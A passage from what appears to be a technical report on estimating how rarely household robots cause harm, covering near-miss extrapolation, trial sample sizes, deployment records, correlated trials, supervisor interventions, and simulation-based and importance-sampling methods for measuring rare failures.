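| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish one row from the next. The result also covers only contact, and most contacts with a slow arm cause no lasting injury.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method against real crashes at five junctions in Leeds, England. The researchers simulated traffic at each junction, measured how many seconds each pair of vehicles was from colliding, and extrapolated to zero seconds to estimate how often vehicles would crash. With simulated drivers that had learned from real traffic, the average prediction from five separate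 runs fell within the 95% interval of the police crash figures at all five junctions.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the intervals were wide. A junction with three crashes in three years had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five runs, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the pooled curve stopped about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so it implied that crashes were impossible, although police had recorded two in three years. With drivers that followed simple fixed rules, the method gave no usable predictions.

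In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) review near-miss measures at junctions and find that none works for every kind of conflict. Basic time to collision suits one car following another, and the time gap between two road users crossing the same spot suits a car and a pedestrian. A robot would need even more measures, because its distance from a person doesn't show whether it has left a stove on.

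### Whether minor accidents predict severe ones

Safety managers have long assumed that severe accidents follow from many minor ones. After studying about 50,000 workplace incidents, Herbert Heinrich proposed in the 1930s that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If such a ratio held for robots, a log of near misses would be enough to predict deaths.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on more than 27,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each permanently disabling injury in one year multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the next year by 6.6. But large mines have more accidents of every kind, and when the researchers adjusted for hours worked and other incidents, the figure fell to 1.37. The figure for each near miss fell from 1.08 to 1.02, and minor injuries no longer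 had a statistically significant effect.

In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis for 2006 to 2017. They adjusted for hours worked and examined each kind of incident separately. Each near miss raised the odds of a later fatal accident by about 3%. This time minor injuries had a significant effect and disabling injuries did not, so the pattern is not very stable. The near misses in both studies were serious events, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions.

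Reporting can even reverse the relationship between incidents and deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research in construction and commercial aviation in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths, possibly because pressure to keep the numbers low discouraged reporting. In the mines, reports of near misses rose by 67% in the year after a fatal accident. A robot that logs events automatically would avoid some of this problem, but its maker still decides which events to log.

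Linda Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious incidents found that minor accidents provide information about the causes of severe ones only within the same category of hazard. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, American investigators likewise concluded that ordinary injury rates do not predict a site's risk of catastrophe. A robot's near misses with knives are therefore evidence about cuts, but an assessor who wants to know about fires has to look for near misses with heat. For example, a robot might leave a blanket on a heater that happens to be off, but it will record this as a near miss only if its developers made it check for such hazards.

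## What present robot trials can show

Researchers usually test a robot policy by having it attempt each task somewhere between 10 and 50 times and counting its successes. So few attempts leave a wide margin of error. If a share S of n independent trials succeed, the standard error of that share is

√(S(1 − S) / n)

If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the standard error of its success rate is about 0.11 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 72%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose policies, reports a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials. It recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task, which cuts the margin to about 10 points. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on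 how many objects the trials include. For such a claim, ten attempts at each of five new mugs give a sample size of five.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing policies, one policy succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The first policy's success rate was about 19 percentage points higher, but the two could still be equally good. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, the difference would be clear.

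The number of trials needed for each policy is

n ≈ (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. The multipliers allow a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and give 80% power. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. By the same formula, 50 trials per policy can reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points, and 20 trials a gap of about 43.

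### Stopping early

Testers can save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. In an ordinary test, checking the result after every trial raises the chance of a false conclusion, because a lucky streak can end the test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test that allows for these repeated checks and keeps the error rate at a chosen level. Gao and colleagues report that a test of this kind used 10 to 50 trials, up to 32% fewer than other methods with the same accuracy and power. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial credit, so a robot that completes four of five steps scores higher than one that completes none.

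To show that a robot's rate of harm is below p, the zero-failure rule requires about 3/p tasks without a harmful failure, however well the first ones go. Testers can stop early only to reject the robot, after a harmful failure.

### The Toyota study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), one of the most careful studies of robot policies, compared policies trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on only one. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute, ran 1,800 real trials with two-armed tabletop robots and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy attempted each task 50 times on real robots under each set of conditions.

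The people running the real trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order. Between runs, they used an image overlaid on the camera view to put the objects back in the same places. A separate group rescored about 27% of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

Policies that were trained broadly and then on a particular task generally did better than policies trained only on that task. In simulation, they did significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 when the team changed features such as lighting, colours and textures. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials.

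The study was designed to compare policies, so its success rates are poor predictors of performance in a home. The team chose tasks hard enough that they expected about 50% success, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. The trials also provide little evidence about harm. If nobody was hurt in any of the 1,800 trials, the zero-failure rule would support a harm rate of at most 1 in 600, averaged over several policies. One task required the robot to slice an apple with a knife, and 50 attempts without harm by one policy would support a rate of at most 5.8%. Measuring a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would also require better scoring, since the 2.3% disagreement rate is 230 times as high.

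### Success rates in 2026

More recent policies still fail often on difficult tasks. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models control a simulated arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, a key turns the opposite way from usual. In another, a card is too thin to pick up from above, so the arm has to slide it to the edge of a board first. Each task had three versions, so every model faced 120 situations.

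| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |

The margin of error on 120 trials is about 9 percentage points at a 50% success rate, so the difference between the top two could be chance. Four specialised robot policies, after extra training on successful runs, had success rates of at most 16.1% on 31 situations they had not trained on. Xie and colleagues had checked that the obvious approach fails in every situation, so these rates probably understate success on ordinary chores.

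The first-attempt successes also include runs in which the robot made an error and repaired it. GPT-6 Astra did this in 87% of its first-attempt successes, so only about 8 of its 120 runs had no error. A repaired error can still do harm, as when a robot drops and breaks a glass and then fetches another. For most tasks, the simulator restores the scene before a second or third attempt. In a real kitchen, a person would have to do this, if it were possible at all.

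Tests in real homes give similar numbers. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

These are all rates of task failure. Suppose a household accepts harm in one of every 10,000 tasks, and its robot fails 44% of the time. If only failed tasks cause harm, the household can accept harm from at most 1 in 4,400 failures. A trial that records only success and failure cannot show whether the robot meets that standard, even with thousands of attempts.

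### Records of real operation

Robots at work have accumulated much more exposure than robots in studies. The largest count is for Stretch, a single-purpose robot that Boston Dynamics says has autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes across its fleet, which now handles about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Among humanoids, Agility Robotics' Digit has more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. Digit moved more than 100,000 containers for GXO in 2025, according to The Robot Report.

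Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) describes an endurance test by Figure in which a Figure 03 robot, connected to a power cable, walked on a treadmill for nine days. It took 1.2 million steps, about as many as Figure's robots took in their whole deployment at BMW.

| Record | Exposure | Harm rate that a clean record would support (95% confidence) |
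|---|---|---|
| Stretch, all sites | 50 million boxes | 1 in 17 million boxes |
| Digit, all sites | 65,000 hours | 1 in 22,000 hours |
| Digit at GXO | 100,000 containers | 1 in 33,000 containers |
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 hours | 1 in 420 hours |
| Figure 03 on a treadmill | 216 hours | 1 in 72 hours |
| Figure's household trials | 30 homes | 1 in 10 homes |

These totals come without counts of injuries or near misses, so the last column assumes there were none. The bottom row covers hazards specific to a home, such as a steep staircase or an unstable shelf. Even if no such hazard led to harm in the 30 homes, up to a tenth of all homes could still have one that would.

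Agility says Digit has shown that it can operate "safely and reliably". Its 65,000 hours without an injury support a rate of at most 9.2 injuries per 100 full-time workers, the official unit for workplace injuries. The rate for people in American warehouses is 4.4, so Digit would need about twice as many injury-free hours to show that it matches them. The total also doesn't separate hours near people from hours when Digit worked alone.

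The source of the hours is also unclear. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that the company had deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a sceptical analysis of the company's finances for investors, counts nine committed facilities but only one customer-confirmed deployment, with three robots at the main customer. Three robots running nonstop would need about two and a half years to reach 65,000 hours, so the total probably combines several sites, and perhaps several versions of the robot.

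The published total of 1,250 hours for Figure's robots at BMW does not show how many robots worked or how regularly. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March 2025 a Figure robot only practised outside production hours. A single robot then began doing the same limited job during production. In February, Figure's chief executive had described a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations". Assembly Magazine (2025) later reported that the pilot used two robots. Even one robot working ten-hour shifts every weekday for 11 months would have run for about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the published total, which suggests that it kept to that schedule for only part of the time.

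heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* gives the pilot's target for placing parts as more than 99% accuracy. Accuracy of exactly 99% would mean 900 misplaced parts out of 90,000. Figure aimed for no interventions in any shift, but does not list the actual number among its highlights.

AgiBot has proposed a measure of robot fleets called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a person's. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, welcomes the idea but warns that powered-on time often includes operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheating. Worken would measure useful work, so a safety assessment would still need a record of harm.

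### Trials that depend on each other

The bounds in the table also assume independent trials. Tasks in the same home partly repeat each other, so another task there adds less information than a task somewhere else.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two trials at the same site. If each trial has variance σ², the total from m trials at one site has a variance of

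mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

instead of mσ². With n trials overall, the effective number of independent trials is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a robot maker records 100,000 tasks without harm, 100 in each of 1,000 homes, and the correlation between tasks in the same home, ρ, is 0.1. The divisor is then 10.9, so the trial is equivalent to about 9,200 independent tasks. The upper bound on the harm rate rises from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 3,100.

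| How the maker spreads 100,000 tasks | Effective number (ρ = 0.1) | Supported harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in each of 10,000 homes | 52,600 | 1 in 17,500 |
| 100 in each of 1,000 homes | 9,200 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1,000 in each of 100 homes | 990 | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 in each of 10 homes | 100 | 1 in 33 |

Testing the robot for longer in the same homes soon adds little evidence. However many tasks it does in 1,000 homes, the effective number of tasks never exceeds 1,000/ρ, or 10,000 in this example.

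For rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that a given task causes harm in a home where another task already has. It would be about 0.1 if a few homes were dangerous, with harm in one task out of ten, and the rest were safe. A hundred tasks would almost certainly cause harm at least once in a dangerous home, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of homes tested. If no harm occurs in 1,000 homes, at most 3 in 1,000 are dangerous, and at most 1 task in 3,300 causes harm overall, which is close to the formula's answer.

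That is a strong correlation, and the true correlation could be much weaker. With ρ at 0.001, the same 100,000 tasks would count as about 91,000. A maker could estimate ρ for task failures, which are common, but ρ for injuries may differ. It is safer to spread a trial over more homes, because the result then depends less on ρ.

Published studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. The 120 situations in *LEAF* come from 40 tasks. If ρ within a task were 0.5, they would count as 60 independent situations, and the margin of error would grow from 9 points to about 13. Gao and colleagues advise calculating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of individual trials.

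### When clean tests lower confidence

Nobody knows the correlation before a trial. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let an assessor state how likely it is that failures cluster, then find the least confidence the assessor could reasonably have after the tests. A small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one example, 100,000 clean tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the same tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10 at the same confidence.

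More tests without a failure can even lower an assessor's confidence that a program is reliable. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses. In the least favourable case, it fails exactly that often and has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million tests without a failure. But if the tests are so alike that either all of them fail or none do, a run of any length without a failure is unsurprising. An assessor who initially gave this explanation a 0.35% chance should consider it about 100 times as likely as the reliable program after a million tests without a failure.

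A robot may have a long run without recorded failures because the tests are flawed. For example, they may all be easy, or the people checking the results may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather evidence against such explanations before relying on the run. A maker could do this by planting known hazards and checking whether observers report them.

A few isolated failures can help by showing that the tests don't all have the same result, as perfectly correlated tests would. Software that might have no faults also avoids the problem, because it could produce a failure-free run of any length. Salako and Zhao think fault-free software is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for a car that relies on machine learning, and a household robot's policy is much more like the car's software.

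### Shared software

A larger fleet covers more homes, but every robot running the same policy has the same faults. Suppose the policy treats lit candles as ornaments. Ten thousand robots could work through October without causing harm, then all encounter lit candles in December. If October's conditions affect the whole fleet, all of that month's tasks belong to one group in the formula, and the effective number of tasks can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.001, October's tasks count as at most 1,000 independent tasks, however large the fleet is. Running the robots for a whole year would help more than doubling the fleet.

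The same limit applies to claims about a training method. The TRI LBM Team notes that its intervals describe particular trained policies and do not account for random differences between training runs. A thousand robots running one policy therefore provide evidence about only one training run.

### Counting interventions

Gao and colleagues recommend recording assisted completions and retries separately from successes the robot achieved alone. When a supervisor steps in to prevent harm, an assessor also has to estimate how the task would otherwise have ended.

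Suppose a robot does 10,000 tasks under a supervisor, who stops it 40 times because someone seems to be in danger. Nobody gets hurt. The harm rate this trial supports for the robot working unsupervised depends heavily on what would have happened without those 40 stops.

| How many stops prevented harm | Supported harm rate without a supervisor (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 |
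| All 40 | 1 in 190 |

The top row shows the usual way to report such a trial, and it makes the robot look safest. Counting every stop as a harmful failure is cautious but probably too strict, since a nervous supervisor will stop the robot when no harm was about to happen. A compromise is to recreate each stop with a dummy, or in simulation, and let the policy continue. If the robot hits the dummy in 1 of 20 repeats, that stop counts as 0.05 of a harmful failure, and 40 such stops count as 2 harmful failures. The reconstruction can also be wrong, because a real child might have moved away or run towards the robot.

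Work done by a remote operator should not count toward the policy's exposure. If operators take over whenever a task looks difficult, the policy's clean record comes mostly from easy tasks. The maker should report the difficult tasks separately and say that there is not yet evidence that the policy can do them safely.

If nobody logged the interventions, an assessor can still allow for them roughly. Let c be the share of harmful failures that the supervisor prevents. After n tasks without harm, the supported rate for the robot alone is

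3 / ((1 − c)·n)

If a supervisor prevents 90% of harm, 10,000 tasks without harm support a rate of at most 1 harm in 330 tasks for the robot working unsupervised. If the supervisor prevents 99%, the same record supports a limit of only 1 in 33. A clean record therefore proves less about the robot when the supervisor is better. A maker could estimate the share of harm a supervisor prevents by staging dangers with a dummy at unannounced times and counting how many the supervisor stops.

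## Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulation is an easy way to enlarge a small trial, because a computer can run thousands of simulated tasks overnight and a simulated robot can't hurt anyone. But if the simulator makes objects slightly too easy to grip, it will overstate the robot's success rate however many tasks it runs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that repeating simulations reduces random error but not systematic modelling errors.

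A statistical method called prediction-powered inference can correct this error with a few real trials. Astronomers, for example, can have a computer classify a huge number of galaxies, have people classify a few of the same galaxies, and use the differences to correct the computer's totals. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and called their version SureSim.

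### How the correction works

An assessor first draws many scenes at random from the conditions of real use. A scene might be a particular mug at a particular spot on a table. The policy attempts every scene in simulation. The assessor then picks a few of these scenes at random, has the real robot attempt them, and subtracts the simulated score from the real score in each. The average difference estimates the simulator's error, and the assessor adds it to the average simulated score.

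If n scenes have both a real score Y and a simulated score f, and N more have only a simulated score, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

where the first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers all n + N scenes. In one of the SureSim experiments, the robot's average score was 0.246 in real trials and 0.188 in simulated copies of the same scenes, a gap of 0.058. The average over all 760 simulated scenes was about 0.175, so the corrected estimate is about 0.233.

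The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, because the first term averages out to the real score minus the simulated one, and the second adds the simulated one back. This would hold even if the simulator produced random numbers, but the gaps between real and simulated scores would vary widely from scene to scene, and the confidence interval would be wide. Simulation narrows the interval only if the gaps vary less than the real scores do.

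The guarantee depends on random selection. If the simulated scenes are easier than those in real use, or if the assessor picks convenient scenes for the real trials, the correction will be wrong.

### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the extra simulated scenes, they took objects from an existing collection and removed kinds that had no counterpart among the real objects, such as plates. The method requires random selection, so they met this requirement only approximately.

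The trials tested whether the first policy, which had learned to put a tomato on a plate, could do the same with other objects. Each paired trial used one object, and its score was an average over five starting positions, with partial credit for a grasp. The 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide with 60 real objects alone, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

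The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so this is equivalent to needing about 27% fewer real trials. Badithela and colleagues measured a saving of just over 25%. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%, with up to 2,100 extra simulated objects. Most of that saving came from the first 500 objects, after which the remaining uncertainty came almost entirely from the 60 pairs.

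The researchers then left out the hardest starting position for the second policy. Its average real score rose to 0.983, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation saved no real trials. The real scores now hardly varied, and the gaps between real and simulated scores varied twice as much. Safety testing may well have the same problem, because a robot that is fit for release will cause no harm in nearly every trial, so its results will hardly vary either.

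### The correlation limit

SureSim adds the full correction whatever the quality of the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, instead give the simulated scores a weight that depends on how well they track the real ones. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores, scene by scene, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate to

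(1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) × the variance from real trials alone

With unlimited simulation, N/(N + n) approaches 1 and the remaining share of the variance approaches 1 − ρ². The number of real trials needed for a given precision falls to the same fraction of its original value.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Real trials needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 98% | 978 |
| 0.59 | 65% | 652 |
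| 0.72 | 48% | 482 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 190 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 20 |
| 0.9995 | 0.1% | 1 |

These are best cases. SureSim's savings were about half as large at the same correlations, probably because its intervals are valid for any number of trials, which makes them wider. Badithela and colleagues found that with few real trials, the weighted method's intervals can miss the true average more often than they should. The weight also has to be estimated from the data, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that with few real trials and a weak correlation, estimating it can make the result worse than ignoring the simulator.

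### Why rare harm stays out of reach

Suppose the household robot completes 60 real tasks without harming anyone. A simulator runs the same 60 tasks, also without harm, and then a million others, of which 10 end in harm. All 60 gaps are zero, so the corrected estimate is about 1 harm in 100,000 tasks. The upper bound is much higher, because

real harm rate ≤ simulated harm rate + rate of harm that the simulator misses

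Only the pairs provide evidence about how often the simulator misses harm. By the zero-failure rule, 60 pairs without a missed harm show that it does so in at most about 5% of tasks. The bound on the real harm rate is therefore also about 5%, and running more simulations would not lower it. Showing that the simulator misses harm in at most 1 task in 10,000 would take 30,000 pairs, which requires as many real tasks as testing the robot directly would.

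A better simulator would remove this limit only if the assessor could show that it was better. Cutting real trials a thousandfold requires a correlation of 0.9995 (ρ² = 0.999). If harm is rare and the simulator produces it as often as reality does, the correlation is roughly the share of real harmful failures that the simulator reproduces in the same scenes, so it could miss only about 1 in 2,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 real harmful failures, all of them reproduced in simulation. At 1 harm per 10,000 tasks, collecting that many would take about 60 million real tasks.

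Luo and colleagues note that their method is for averages, and that measuring rare extremes is a separate part of validation. The method can still help estimate how often the common steps that lead to harm occur. If a robot drops something in 1 task out of 100, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 drops, or 9,600 real tasks. A simulator with a correlation of 0.72 could reduce the number of real tasks to about 4,600.

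### Simulators as betting advice

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to help set bets on real trials. For each possible value of the robot's average score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before every real trial that this value is wrong. The trial's outcome settles the bet. Once the gambler's wealth reaches $20, the assessor can reject that value with 95% confidence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the interval of values not yet rejected, but the interval remains valid.

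Chen and Weng tried this on a humanoid following movement commands, a wheeled robot doing a task that stood in for putting a peg in a hole, and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum. Across these tests and some artificial data, their intervals were about 52% narrower than those from other methods, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

For harm, however, even the best bets do no better than the zero-failure rule. When a trial ends without harm, a bet against a harm rate of p can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − p). After n clean trials, the wealth is at most 1/(1 − p)^n, which reaches 20 when (1 − p)^n falls to 5%. With 60 clean trials, no simulator could help the gambler reject a harm rate below 4.9%.

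In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for matched pairs. They train a neural network to predict real results from simulations, older versions of the policy and other robots, then correct its predictions using real trials held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in driving and robot manipulation. That is useful for measuring average performance but far from a thousandfold reduction.

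### Choosing which scenes to test for real

Testers can also use a model to decide which real trials are worth running. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. After each trial, they used a statistical model to choose the conditions likely to be most informative to test next. In a study with 2,331 real trials on three tasks, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. They measured how well the robot did its task but did not score harm separately.

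*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding failures directly. The method uses a test that needs few resources, such as a simulation, to suggest scenes for a test that needs more, then learns from the results where the first test is misleading. With the same number of runs of the second test, it found up to twice as many failures as other methods, including severe ones that the others missed. It does not estimate a failure rate, because it deliberately picks dangerous scenes far more often than they occur.

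The results also suggest that simulators may be least informative in the regions that matter most, where failures occur. In those regions of a driving task, the cheap test's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with the full test's predicted scores. By the formula above, a correlation that low saves about 2% of trials.

### Learned video simulators

Conventional simulators calculate movements from the laws of physics, and someone has to build a model of every object. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that predicts the robot's camera images after each movement. The policy receives these images in place of real ones and responds to them. A tester can start the simulation from a photograph of a kitchen and use an image editor to add a knife or a child's hand.

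Some of these simulators predict average success rates well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 real sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 for another learned simulator, and *SimFoundry* (2026) reports 0.911 for simulated scenes that software builds automatically.

These correlations can't go into the formula above, because they compare the averages of whole policies. A simulator could correctly predict that a policy fails in 30% of scenes while placing every failure in the wrong scene. A simulator that did this for every policy would rank them perfectly but do little to reduce the number of real trials needed.

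*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce the way policies fail, mostly using a conventional simulator as the reference. Their predictions of how often policies failed by choosing the wrong action, or by carrying out the right one badly, were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Repeating the reference runs changed these frequencies by only 6 points. The simulator that best tracked success rates across policies had a correlation of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed.

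In 95% of comparisons, the learned simulators also understated the effect of small changes in a scene. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. A robot can therefore look safe in simulation under conditions that make it fail in reality.

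One likely reason is that developers train these simulators mostly on recordings of successful tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline simulators often showed failed grasps as successes. Its own simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but 7.1 points is about 700 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) added failures from a conventional simulator to the training data, which improved predictions for real video and unfamiliar objects. Recordings of robots injuring people are much rarer than recordings of dropped cups, so harm will probably be harder for simulators to learn than ordinary failure.

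*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind, looks at harmful behaviour. The team edited dangerous objects and human hands into images of a robot's workspace and ran a policy in the simulator. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the hazards are real, but the team chose the scenes because they were dangerous, so the results don't show how often a robot would cause harm in a home.

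### Contact, liquids and people

Much of the harm a robot can do depends on what happens after it touches something, and contact is hard to simulate. According to *PlayWorld*, small errors in the timing or force of a contact can change the whole outcome. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulated scene is typically stable until the robot makes contact, and then objects may fall apart or change shape. The Google DeepMind team saw an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one.

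Images also reveal little about force. A video of a gripper closing on a hand could look much the same whether the grip is gentle or breaks a finger. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts touch as well as vision, which could help. But the paper assesses the simulator's reliability by comparing success rates, so a good result would not show that it predicts injuries.

Conventional simulators model rigid objects fairly well but have more trouble with cloth, food and liquids. If a robot spills hot soup, where the soup goes determines whether anyone gets burned. Simulations can also be too short to show slow hazards. The Google DeepMind simulations last 8 seconds, and a blanket on a heater takes far longer than that to catch fire.

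People are probably the hardest part to simulate. A simulated toddler makes only the movements that were programmed or learned from training videos, so it may never grab the robot's arm or crawl under it, as a real one might. SureSim's correction would require real trials of the same scenes, but it would be wrong to run those with a real toddler and a pan of hot soup. A dummy can replace the child in a staged spill, but it can't show how a child would react, so that part of the simulator's error remains unmeasured.

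## Searching simulation for rare failures

Even a perfect simulator would be slow to measure rare harm, because most simulated tasks end safely, just as most real ones do. If a robot fails with probability p and an assessor simulates n tasks from ordinary use, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is

√((1 − p) / (n·p)) ≈ 1 / √(n·p)

as Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, explain. As with road deaths, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the assessor sees, and an error of 10% takes about 100 of them.

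*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over bumps and hollows. The robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or one in about 2,800. At that rate, 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. If a household robot harmed someone once in a million tasks, 100 harmful failures would take about 100 million runs.

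### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the assessor simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then gives each failure in them a smaller weight. Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from n runs is

(1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight. If the test includes a scene 50 times as often as real use does, each failure in that scene counts as a fiftieth of a failure, and the two effects cancel on average.

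Suppose a child is near the stove in 1% of the household robot's tasks. The robot harms someone in 1 of every 100 such tasks and in no others, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need a million runs to produce 100 failures. An assessor who puts a child near the stove in half of all runs needs only 20,000.

| Scene | Share of real use | Share of the test | Weight | Runs | Harmful failures |
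|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child near the stove | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Any other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 10,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is still about 10%, but it takes only a fiftieth of the runs.

### Learning which scenes are dangerous

The assessor in this example already knew where the danger was. He et al. instead use earlier runs to train a small neural network, called a criticality model, to predict it. For the Go2, they label the last four time steps before each failure as dangerous and the steps of successful runs as safe. The network then scores the risk of any combination of the robot's current state and a possible bump in the ground ahead.

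There are 10,000 possible bumps, which differ in position, radius and height. If the highest score among them is above 0.3, the simulator normally picks the next bump, s, with probability

q(s) = (1 − ε) · C(s) / ΣC + ε / 10,000

where C is the risk score and ε is 1%, the share of choices that ignore the score. At other times, every bump is equally likely. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because the weights depend only on P and q, which the simulator knows exactly. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average.

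He and colleagues also used the score to improve the robot by training a specialist policy on the dangerous scenes and having it take over from the original policy whenever the score was high. In about 120,000 weighted runs of each system, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. The original policy failed in 681 weighted runs where the new system succeeded, so the weighted runs produced at least 681 failures of the original policy. About 120,000 plain runs would have produced only about 43.

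One weakness is that the same risk score guides the training, the switch to the specialist and the choice of test scenes. If the score is too low for some kind of bump, the specialist gets little practice with it and rarely takes over in those situations, and the test rarely includes them. Choosing test scenes with a separately trained score would make the test less likely to miss the same bumps.

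### How a few large weights can ruin an estimate

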